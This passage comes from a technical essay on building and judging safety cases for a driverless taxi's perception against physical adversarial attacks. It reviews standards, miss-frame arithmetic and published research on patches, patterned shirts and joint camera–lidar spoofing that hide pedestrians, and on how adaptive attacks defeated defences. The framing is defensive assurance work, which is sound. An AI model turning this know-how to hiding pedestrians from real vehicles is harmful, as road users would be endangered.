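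This set is far harder to work with, because nobody can list every object that $10,000 would buy and R has to be either a real photograph or a simulation. A developer who uses simulation also has to show that the images match real ones, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often handle sensor noise such as lidar reflections badly. Certified defences have the same problem, because they prove robustness only over a stated set, which may be the wrong one.

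### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that it covers the AI system and its models, and that developers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the developer begins by constructing a safety argument and defining safety requirements for the AI system, then manages the data and develops the model. The specification recommends deriving the requirements from:

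- the system's functional requirements and the safety requirements allocated to the AI system;
- definitions of the input space;
- the safety properties wanted of the AI;
- safety analyses of the AI system;
- shortcomings that appear in operation.

The list of sources doesn't include attackers. A developer could still cover them by defining the input space to include objects designed to deceive the detector, or by treating such objects as a cause in the safety analysis. Another developer could reply that ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats, and leave the objects to the security team. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, lists a separate ISO technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks and separate guidance on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, which was then still in development. The list of sources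 thus permits a requirement about adversarial inputs, meaning inputs designed to cause an error, but doesn't clearly demand one. An assessor shouldn't treat conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence that anyone tested the taxi's detector against objects designed to deceive it.

The specification's AI lifecycle also presupposes finished safety analyses and system-level requirements, as *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) explains. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which nobody has done for Level 3 systems. A developer who follows the specification carefully could therefore meet a target for missed pedestrians without showing that the target is strict enough.

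### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns one machine-learning component. Its six stages are setting the scope, defining the component's safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it in the vehicle. Each stage comes with a pattern in Goal Structuring Notation that the developer fills in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to pedestrian emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the AMLAS process.

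The guidance shows how a safety requirement can be made measurable. At the vehicle level, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the vehicle is 50 metres away. For the network, this becomes requirements such as finding any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing features within 5 pixels of their true position, both for any pose and throughout a defined range of lighting.

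In AMLAS, "shall" marks what a developer must do, while notes and examples only clarify. Robustness requirements are compulsory. A note describes robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but are similar to it, such as flooded roads or a failed sensor. An object designed to be unlike anything in the training data fits this description poorly. Another note limits security requirements to those that affect how safety-critical the network's output is, which would surely include protection against interference that hides a pedestrian from the network.

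The clearest duty applies at deployment, when developers "shall consider erroneous inputs" to the model and record them in a log. Hawkins and colleagues name adversarial behaviours as one possible source of these inputs. The developer must then argue that the vehicle monitors for the logged errors and responds acceptably. The guidance also includes errors that arise from the complexity of the surroundings, so the duty seems to cover images of hostile objects even when the camera has recorded the scene faithfully.

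Engineers are therefore required to consider adversarial inputs, but testing against them is only suggested. The University of York says in its web guidance on verifying trained models that engineers "may" assess adversarial vulnerabilities through suitable tests. AMLAS does offer a good principle for such tests, which is that the people who verify the model should try to break it and should hide their test data from the people who train it. Otherwise, a developer can retrain the network to pass a known example without fixing the underlying weakness. For example, if the test team finds a panel that hides pedestrians from the detector, a detector retrained to recognise that panel may still fail on a different one.

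The error-tolerance measures in the guidance suit accidental errors better than deliberate interference. In one example, a pedestrian detector is right in only 80% of frames, so the vehicle uses the majority result from several frames. If errors are independent, the majority of five frames is right about 94% of the time. But the object beside the crossing is in all five frames, so the errors are likely to occur together, and taking the majority may not correct them.

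### The Adelard templates and their sensor example

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-argument templates at Adelard for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, with a driverless transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind. One template covers a camera whose software classifies objects. Its top claim is that the sensor has some property P, such as meeting its object-recognition requirements. Two branches of argument support this claim.

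One branch bases confidence on how the component was developed. The developer argues that the algorithm suits the task, the software tools are trustworthy, the data is adequate and competent people followed a sound training process. The other branch bases confidence on real and simulated trials. A further claim must justify how the developer combines the two, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as extremely important and technically challenging. For example, good development might justify an initial belief that the failure rate is low, which the developer then confirms or revises using the trial results.

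Several of the defeaters in the templates concern deliberate interference. Somebody may have poisoned the training data with examples that teach the network a mistake. The algorithm may also be so unstable that a small change in the image changes its answer. The suggested remedies for instability are testing with small changes, such as added noise, and using several networks together. But noise is random, and the 50 objects showed that random changes are a weak substitute for an attacker's best choice.

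The templates in the Adelard report mostly leave adversarial inputs to security guidance. One defeater is that nobody has defined a suitable threat model, and the entry beside it places security-informed safety outside the scope of the guidance. If the developer has not considered how safety and security interact, the remedy is to adopt security-informed safety as set out in PAS 11281. The monitors that watch over the sensor are a partial exception. An attacker might present inputs that make a monitor lose confidence and so force the vehicle into a degraded mode, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a developer may have to answer this defeater in the safety case.

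The opposite problem, high confidence in a wrong answer, deserves as much attention. One monitor they describe alters the most influential parts of an image many times and counts how often the prediction stays the same. An attacker could design an object that produces a wrong but stable answer, and the monitor would then report high confidence. A similar problem affects their calculation that five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9 (finding 90% of what is there), reach 0.991 by majority vote. The arithmetic is right, and they insist on evidence about dependence between the sensors, but that evidence would be very hard to get if an attacker designed an object to fool all five at once.

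### From missed frames to a crash

The Adelard report gives sample claims that a vehicle has "at most 89 crashes per million miles" and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) object that the template has no argument leading from the detector's figure to the vehicle's. They supply a linking argument called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

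1. The top claim limits the probability that the vehicle crashes because the perception component made an error.
2. The developer divides such crashes into patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would be hazardous in it. A separate claim covers crashes that fit no pattern.
3. For each pattern, the developer multiplies three quantities: how often the situation arises, how likely the errors are in that situation, and how likely a crash is if both occur.
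4. The developer splits the likelihood of the errors by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowds.
5. A formula for each condition connects the sequence of errors to the error rate in a single frame, which engineers can measure.

This calculation excludes most errors. A detector that misses a parked car 80 metres away on a side street scores worse on a standard benchmark, but the error does no harm, so the linking argument does not count it.

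Salay and colleagues analyze a vehicle approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that runs at 10 frames a second. Physics and simulation show that the shortest hazardous interruption in braking is 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames. The tracking software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it for 9 consecutive frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.

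In tests on recorded drives, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames. The researchers raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more in the 55 frames of an approach is about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes they had only 67 frames. The measured miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but they had to assume 11% because the sample was so small, which raises the probability to about 1 in 485. Combining both conditions gives an upper limit of roughly 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. They assume one approach every 500 metres, so this limit would permit a crash every 5,000 kilometres. The limit is deliberately pessimistic, and nobody would accept it as proof of safety, but the developer can use the calculation to see how to improve it. Almost 90% of it comes from the crowded scenes, so more data on those would help most.

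The case study has no attacker, and its result depends heavily on errors being independent between frames. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. If all 55 frames fail together, the probability in ordinary scenes rises from 1 in 87,000 to the single-frame rate of 6.7%, a nearly 6,000-fold increase. An attacker wants this persistent failure. If an attacker's object always fools the detector, the probability of the hazardous errors is 1, and only the rarity of attacks and the vehicle's other protections limit the risk.

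### A pedestrian missed for k frames

The same reasoning applies to the taxi. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the crossing when the taxi is D metres away and stays in its path. The taxi travels at v metres a second, its perception runs at F frames a second, and it needs s metres to stop. If perception misses the pedestrian for the first k frames, the taxi has covered kv/F metres before it starts to react. It stops in time only if

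D − kv/F ≥ s, or k ≤ F(D − s)/v.

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres a second. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance s is about 23 metres. If D is 40 metres and F is 10 frames a second, the taxi can tolerate 12 missed frames.

| Frames missed | Distance when the taxi detects the pedestrian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m | Stops 17 m short |
| 12 | 23.3 m | Stops 0.3 m short |
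| 13 | 21.9 m | Hits the pedestrian at 13 km/h |
| 15 | 19.2 m | Hits at 24 km/h |
| 20 | 12.2 m | Hits at 41 km/h |
| 24 | 6.7 m | Hits at 50 km/h, before braking starts |

One missed frame costs only 1.4 metres. The pedestrian is in danger once the misses last 1.3 seconds.

Tracking helps less here than it did with the stopped car. The tracker can keep a pedestrian in memory only if the detector has found the person at least once, and an object that works from the start prevents that first detection. If the taxi also waits for 5 consecutive detections before it brakes, much as the TIGARS team proposed for its golf cart, the last 4 detections use up time and reduce the tolerance from 12 missed frames to 8. The developer needs a separate pattern for phantoms, where the hazardous error is a false detection that lasts 5 frames while another vehicle follows closely behind.

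Assuming that misses are independent between frames would make the taxi look far safer than it is. With a 5% miss rate in each frame, the probability of 13 consecutive misses would be about 1 in 80 million billion. But if a hostile object hides the pedestrian throughout 1 approach in 100, that probability is 1 in 100, whatever the miss rate on ordinary pedestrians. The developer therefore has to measure misses over whole approaches as well as in single frames.

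### Claims worth making

"The detector is robust to adversarial attack" is too strong a claim without an assumption about the attacker. "The detector finds every pedestrian, whatever anyone puts beside the crossing" is precise but false, because a large enough board can hide a pedestrian. A reviewer could easily find a defeater for either claim in a safety case.

Other claims are true but too weak to matter. A proof that the output doesn't change when every pixel changes by less than 0.06 may be correct, but it supports almost no conclusion about the crossing. An accuracy of 93% on ordinary pedestrians is necessary for normal driving, but an attacker may be able to raise the 7% error rate. The Adelard report's sample claim that a tracker identifies 80% of pedestrians visible for at least one second is more useful because it includes a duration, although it still lacks a speed.

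A usable claim for the taxi might read: "In daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the combined sensors miss a pedestrian for more than 12 consecutive frames, starting at 40 metres, in no more than 1 approach in 5,850. This holds for any object that the assumed attackers can place beside a crossing without blocking the view of the pedestrian." The claim identifies the attackers, the conditions, the harmful error and an acceptable rate, so an assessor can say what would prove it false. Each number comes from the vehicle or the attacker assumption.

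The word "any" is still a problem, because tests can cover only the objects that somebody thought to build. The developer could narrow the claim to the objects that a test team produced with $10,000 and three months. That claim is easier to support, but the safety case then needs a separate, explicit argument for extending it to the objects a real attacker might make.

The developer can also relax the requirement on the network by slowing the taxi to 30 km/h before the crossing, which raises the tolerance from 12 missed frames to 36, or 3.6 seconds. An object that prevents detection only from certain angles or distances may well fail to do so at some point during that time.

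## What evidence can support a claim of resilience to physical attack?

The developer claims that, whatever the assumed attackers put beside a crossing, the taxi misses a pedestrian for more than 12 consecutive frames in at most 1 in 5,850 approaches. No single experiment can support this whole claim. A track test uses real sensors but covers few objects. A mathematical proof covers every object of a stated kind, but an attacker may bring a different kind. The developer therefore has to combine several sorts of evidence and rely on each only for the part of the claim it supports.

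### Simulated attacks on the whole vehicle

Studies of attacks often count the single frames in which a detector misses an object. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether such misses would make a car run a stop sign. They printed stop signs with patterns from published attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four object detectors missed them at each distance. They then simulated a car with these miss rates and ordinary tracking, planning and control software, and drove it towards the sign ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

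The car never ran the stop sign, although the patterns hid the sign 45% of the time on average over five pairs of attack and detector, and the most effective pattern hid it 71% of the time. The patterns worked best from far away, where the car didn't yet need to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and in one case the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

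*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware with the whole driving system running. A developer would be wrong to cite it as reassurance, because Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which a miss matters, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose from zero to about 70% on average. At 35 mph, braking at 6 m/s² instead of gently cut the success rate of one original attack from up to half of the runs to none, but the redesigned version still succeeded in at least 90% of runs with the harder braking.

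The pedestrian results are more worrying for the taxi's safety case. The researchers repeated the experiment with a patterned T-shirt from an earlier attack and a redesigned version of it. At 30 mph, close to the taxi's 50 km/h, a simulated car using the newest of the three detectors hit the wearer in 10% of runs with the original shirt and 80% with the redesigned one.

These cars relied on cameras alone, so the figures don't apply directly to a taxi that also has lidar and radar. The simulation could also make attacks look less effective than they are. It dropped detections at random at the measured rate for each distance, which makes a long run of misses less likely than it may be with a real object.

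The traffic situation also affects the result. In the simulation benchmark *Safety2Drive* (2025), a printed patch noticeably reduced object detection when another vehicle passed in the opposite direction but had little effect during right turns, while camouflage on an object showed the reverse. The developer therefore can't test an object at one simulated crossing and assume the same result at the others. Simulation is most useful for finding the distances, speeds and crossings where a miss does the most harm, so engineers know what to test on the track.

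### Attacks on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put altered stop signs and 25 mph signs in front of four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years that read traffic signs and display them to the driver. Researchers can inspect the software of a simulated car, but manufacturers keep theirs secret, so the team designed the patterns on publicly available detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public detector, with three drives for each at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

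The attack failed every time in 28 combinations. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, it succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 52% reported in the original papers for attacks carried over to unfamiliar detectors.

The average success rate is a poor guide to the risk for a fleet, because someone attacking that car would choose one of the two patterns that always worked, and other cars with the same software would probably miss the sign too. A developer who tests 30 objects on the taxi should therefore report the success rate of the most effective one as well as the average.

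Memory seems to be part of the reason so many attacks failed. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. Recalculating the success rates of published attacks to allow for this reduced one from 57% to 6.6%, even though the attacker knew the detector's internals. But memory helps attacks that use false signs, because a single detection is enough. For one attack method tested on unfamiliar detectors, the recalculated rate was 64% for false signs and 12% for hidden ones.

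This design does little to protect the pedestrian at the crossing, because the taxi can't assume that a person it saw a minute ago is still on the kerb, as it can with a stop sign. The low test speed also made the attack easier to defeat. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but only 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so a taxi in traffic has far fewer chances to make the single detection it needs.

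An older study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had a different result. It reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently deceived one commercial system in real driving. Both results can be correct because cars differ so much, so a developer can't rely on test results from another company's vehicle.

### How much 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

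p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 17,525 | 0.017%, or 1 in 5,850 |

A pattern that failed in all three runs, as in the commercial-car test, could therefore still work more than half the time. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs are unlikely to change results that show no variation, partly because the system has several chances to detect the sign in each run. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about how the system works and doesn't follow from the count of failures.

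Supporting the taxi's claim would take 17,525 runs without a collision, or about 27,750 runs in total if one attack succeeds. The researchers needed more than two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each, or about 20 runs an hour. At that pace, the developer would need more than 800 hours of track time. The light and weather would change during those hours, and the developer might have to start again after a software update.

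Even if every attack in a test fails, the result applies only to attacks chosen in the same way. If a vehicle drives past one panel 300 times on a sunny afternoon and the panel never works, the test shows that this panel rarely works on sunny afternoons. If the test team instead builds 300 different objects and none works, the developer can say that fewer than about 1% of the objects made by that process would work.

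But an attacker can keep searching for a better design. Suppose 1 design in 200 reliably hides a pedestrian. A developer who tests 300 designs has a 22% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tries 1,000 designs at home, on sensors of the same model, has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and can then use it at every crossing. The developer's bound of 1% would be correct for the share of designs that work, but it would greatly underestimate that attacker's success rate.

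### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Defences for image recognition have repeatedly looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically for them. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), one early study evaded ten methods of detecting altered images, and a later one defeated seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These tests were an improvement but still weren't enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. It circumvented all 13 using only well-known tools, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. A common fault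 in the original tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

Developing an attack on a defense can be quick. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack that took two and a half hours from first reading the code to the final result, and describes that time as typical. Although the attackers in the taxi's safety case have no copy of the code, they have three months.

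Most of that record concerns small changes to digital images. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the taxi's problem because it covers printed patches that hide people from detectors. It reports tests of 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Detection is scored by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding people and penalises false detections. Without a defence, patches reduced the average score to 31. Two defences, NutNet and PAD, each restored it to about 76. In their worst cases, NutNet scored 56 and PAD only 41, so defences with equal averages can differ considerably against an attacker who chooses the patch. PAD also takes around 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for the taxi because it receives ten images a second.

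Zheng and colleagues also found that the defence that was best at locating patches was not the best at keeping people visible to the detector. A developer should therefore measure how many pedestrians the taxi detects rather than how many patches it locates. In the physical tests, the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on. The team photographed the printed patches from no more than 9 metres away, but the taxi has to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres. In this study too, adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the defences, although defences with complex or randomised models resisted them better.

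Adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images, has remained effective for longer than most defences. But protection against one kind of attack doesn't carry over well to others, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, and the training reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Training a taxi's network to ignore printed patches may give it no protection against an object with an unusual shape.

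### What a credible adaptive test includes

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack of its own. Several of their recommendations also apply to the taxi, and a few more follow from the experiments above:

- **Full knowledge.** The testers receive the software and a description of the defence, even though the attacker assumption denies these to real attackers. The result then remains useful if the software leaks.
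- **The whole system.** The attack has to defeat everything between the sensors and the brakes, including the tracker and any attack detector. Testers should also look for a single part whose failure would disable the whole defence.
- **The right measure of success.** Testers who optimise an object for missed frames at any distance may conclude that the taxi is safe, as the first stop-sign results suggested. They should aim for more than 12 consecutive misses from 40 metres.
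- **Several search methods.** One method may fail because it doesn't suit the defence, while another succeeds easily.
- **A check on the testers.** The same team should attack the taxi with the defence switched off. If it fails then too, its failure against the defended taxi is weak evidence that the defence works.
- **A full record.** This includes the attempts that failed, the time and money spent, and the reasons for stopping.

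An assessor can use such a list to reject weak evidence quickly. For example, *AdROD* (2026) tests its detection defence outdoors against a printed patch made with Wang and colleagues' redesigned method. This test is harder than most because the method is designed for the distances that matter. But the method is older than the defence, so the assessor would still want a test against an attack designed to defeat *AdROD* itself.

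### Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, the developer hires people to act as the attacker. They can change their plan when something fails, so the exercise resembles a real attack more closely than tests with a fixed set of objects do. For the taxi, the developer could hold a team to the limits in the attacker assumption, which are $10,000, three months and no inside help, and ask it to make the taxi hit a dummy at a crossing.

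If the team succeeds, the claim is false, at least for that object. A failure is much harder to interpret because each team counts as only one trial. By the formula above, a single failure is consistent with a success rate of up to 95% among similar teams. If five independent teams all fail, the bound falls only to 45%. Lowering it to 1% would require about 300 teams to fail, and no company is likely to hire that many.

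The developer can learn more from the exercise by recording how close each team came to succeeding. If the best object caused 4 consecutive misses, the taxi stayed well below the 12 it can tolerate. If the object caused 11, the developer should assume that a slightly better team would have succeeded, even though both results count as a pass.

Test conditions also matter. *AdROD* also reports good results from a third-party vehicle security challenge, where the vehicle travelled at 20 km/h and the camera took 10 images a second. That vehicle would get about 30 images over 17 metres, while the taxi gets 12 over the same distance at 50 km/h.

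### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, so it avoids the cycle of new defences and new attacks.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) protects classifiers that assign one label to a whole image. It moves a blank mask across the image and records the label at each position. The positions ensure that the mask completely hides the attacker's patch at least once. If the labels disagree, the method adds a second mask to determine which label to trust. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can change the final label for that image, wherever the patch is placed.

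*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser correctly labels 83.9% of unaltered images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For 62.1% of images, PatchCleanser can guarantee the right label against any one square patch that covers 2% of the pixels. The remaining images have no such guarantee, though an attack on them might still fail.

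The safety case for the crossing requires a guarantee about detecting people, which a guarantee about image classification does not provide. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) applies masking to object detection and certifies that a patch cannot hide particular objects. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence, responded to a suspected patch only by raising an alarm, and it also raised false alarms on ordinary images. ObjectSeeker is designed to work without alarms, which suits a taxi better because each false alarm could cause an unnecessary stop.

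Such a certificate could let the developer cover the variety of patches of the certified kind by proof, without building thousands of objects. The taxi can tolerate 12 missed frames, so if it brakes after a single detection, the developer needs a certificate for only one of the first 13 frames in each approach. Suppose engineers record 17,525 ordinary approaches to pedestrians as a statistical sample of scenes and find a certified frame among the first 13 in every one. They could then claim, with 95% confidence, that no such patch would succeed in more than 1 approach in 5,850.

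The weak point is the phrase "of the certified kind". A panel that covers 1% of the image covers about 4% when the taxi is half as far away, which is more than the 2% in the ImageNet result. *CertMask* (2025), which reduces the computation that masking requires, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, and the taxi would need a defence that handles both. A certificate for the camera also doesn't cover the lidar. Attackers can also look for changes that the proof doesn't cover, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack on certified defences, the Shadow Attack.

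Uncertified images are also unlikely to be a random sample. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, 2025) point out that existing methods for certified patch detection fail on images that the network already misclassifies or labels inconsistently when part of the image is covered. For the taxi, these could well include images of a pedestrian at dusk or one half hidden by a parked van, so the developer should report the certified share for such scenes separately.

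### Attacks on several sensors at once

Published research gives little support to the argument, often made by developers, that lidar and radar protect a vehicle when its camera is attacked. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found only six that attacked the fusion of several sensors. Sixteen of the 48 proposed multi-sensor defences, often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack in question. Most of the studies used recorded data or simulation.

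The few tests of sensor fusion are discouraging. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects deceived a camera and a lidar at the same time and evaded every fusion detector tested. In another study, false lidar signals alone compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false camera and lidar signals so that the sensors appear to confirm each other.

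Tests that attack one sensor at a time can't address these results. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this design and explicitly excludes simultaneous attacks. Such tests are a good way to learn how an error in the camera or the radar spreads through the fusion software, and they would support a claim about an attacker who can reach only one of those sensors. But the object beside the crossing is in view of every sensor, so the developer needs tests in which a single object is designed to deceive them all.

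The fusion rule also determines which attacks become easier. Suppose an attacker can hide a pedestrian from the camera and from the lidar in 10% of attempts each, independently, and can create a phantom in each sensor at the same rate.

| When the taxi brakes | Pedestrian hidden | Phantom causes braking |
|---|---|---|
| When either sensor reports an object | 1% | 19% |
| Only when both sensors report it | 19% | 1% |

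A developer who presents evidence only about hidden pedestrians could choose the first rule and report an excellent result, even though that rule makes it much easier for an attacker to stop the taxi in front of a lorry. The safety case needs the results in both columns, measured with the same software settings.

### Detecting an attack while driving

Some defences try to recognise an attack so that the taxi can slow down. *AD²* (2026) proposes such a detector for end-to-end driving systems and studies three attacks on the camera: blur from sound waves, distortion from electromagnetic interference, and digitally inserted ghost objects. The experiments ran the complete driving system, so each mistake affected what the car saw next. The attackers had no inside knowledge of the driving software, so the results are better evidence about outsiders than about someone with a stolen copy. Another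 study evaded ten early detection methods, which is a good reason to ask, before relying on any detector of this kind, for a test in which the attacker adapts to it.

The developer also has to measure false alarms. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary approaches. A fleet that makes 100,000 approaches a day would have about 100 false alarms a day. If one real attack occurs each day, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. This may be acceptable if the taxi responds by slowing to 30 km/h, but not if it stops in the road. Staff who review 100 false alarms a day might also start to ignore them. The developer can easily measure the false-alarm rate from ordinary driving, but the detection rate is much harder to establish because it depends on which attacks people use.

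### Field records

Operating records are the only evidence from real attacks, and they often reveal methods that laboratories would not think worth studying, such as throwing eggs. They can also show how the taxi behaved after an attack, how long the operator took to respond, and whether the same person came back.

Collision-free journeys are weak evidence of resilience to attack, because most journeys involve no attack. Suppose a fleet makes 10 million approaches to crossings without hitting anyone, and someone tries to deceive the vehicle in ten of them. The developer has only ten trials, and ten failed attacks are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an attack success rate of up to 26%. The operator may not know how many attacks there were, because an object that briefly hides a pedestrian and causes no accident leaves nothing obvious in the log.

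To count such attempts, the operator would have to search its recordings for people whom one sensor detected and another missed, then send someone to inspect the location. The developer could then use that count to estimate how often people attack the taxi, which no track test can measure.

### Matching claims to evidence

The table sets out claims that the taxi's developer might make, the evidence that would support each one, and what would remain unproven.

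| Claim | Suitable evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| These 30 objects did not make the taxi hit a dummy | Track runs with the real taxi, reported for each object | Other objects, speeds and weather |
| Attacks like those tested succeed in under 1% of attempts | 300 independent attempts, all failures | The success rate of an attacker who searches for a better design |
| Missed frames rarely lead to a collision | Simulation of the whole vehicle, with sequences of misses recorded on real roads | Attacks aimed at the critical distances, unless the test includes them |
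| A skilled team with $10,000 and three months failed | A red-team exercise with a full record and the closest result | Whether another team would succeed |
| No patch up to a stated size hides a pedestrian from the camera | A certified defence, checked on thousands of recorded approaches | Larger patches, solid objects and the other sensors |
| The other sensors find a pedestrian whom the camera misses | Adaptive attacks on all the sensors with one object | Objects that the testers did not think of |
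| The taxi recognises an attack and slows down | Adaptive tests of the detector, and false-alarm rates from ordinary driving | New kinds of attack |
| People rarely attack the taxi | Field records, with a search for unsuccessful attempts | Whether this will still be true next year |
| The taxi resists any physical attack | None | The developer should replace this claim with narrower ones |

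## Can an acceptable-risk argument hold against an attacker who adapts?

Even with good evidence for each narrower claim about the taxi, the developer must still reach a conclusion about risk. The usual method is to multiply the frequency of harm by its severity, then compare the result with a level that society accepts. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* shows that ISO 26262 and UL 4600 define risk as a combination of probability and severity.

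An acceptable-risk argument works well for a brake part that wears out. It assumes that events occur at stable frequencies and independently of one another, and that the past predicts the future. An attacker who adapts can make all three assumptions false.

### The risk formula under attack

For deliberate interference, the frequency of harm has two factors:

expected harmful events a year = attempts a year × success rate.

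Suppose, with invented figures, that people make 10 attempts a year to interfere with the perception systems of a fleet of driverless taxis, and 1% succeed. The expected number of harmful events is 0.1 a year. If the accepted level is one a year, the developer has a tenfold margin. Then somebody publishes a more effective method, and the next year people make 1,000 attempts, of which 30% succeed. That gives 300 harmful events, 3,000 times the earlier expected number, although the taxis have not changed.

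The number of attempts and the success rate also rise together, so multiplying their averages underestimates the number of events. If nine years in ten are like the quiet year and one is like the bad year, there are 109 attempts a year on average, and the yearly success rate averages 3.9%. Multiplying these gives about 4 events a year, but the true average is about 30.

The frequency of attacks may not be stable, because an attacker, unlike snow, might respond to the safety case after reading it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker chooses the middle one, so the ranking is self-defeating.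 Another attacker might choose whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking self-fulfilling.

Waiting for favorable conditions has a similar effect. Suppose an object hides a pedestrian half the time in low sun on a wet road but never in other conditions, and low sun and a wet road coincide 2% of the time. A track test that sampled conditions as often as they occur would measure a 1% success rate, but an attacker who waited for low sun and a wet road would succeed 50% of the time.

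**Independent events.** Suppose an object has a 1% chance of deceiving a given pedestrian detector. In a fleet of 2,000 taxis with independently developed detectors, it would deceive about 20 taxis. If all 2,000 taxis share one detector, the object has a 1% chance of deceiving them all and a 99% chance of deceiving none. The average number of taxis deceived is 20 in both fleets. But an attacker can keep trying objects until one works, and in the second fleet that object will deceive every taxi.

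Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that putting the same "computer driver" in every vehicle creates a common cause of failure, which could invalidate forecasts that assume failures are independent. Their examples are accidents, such as a defective software update or a power cut that disables traffic signals, but the reasoning applies at least as well to sabotage. The harm may also grow faster than the number of vehicles, because a single taxi stopped in its lane is a nuisance but fifty in the same district could keep a fire engine from reaching a fire.

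Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo call rigorous retrospective assessment "one key component" in building scientific consensus about the safety of automated driving. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic, though Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about fatality rates. Even a much longer record would cover only the attacks that people had already tried, so it may not predict how a vehicle would handle new ones.

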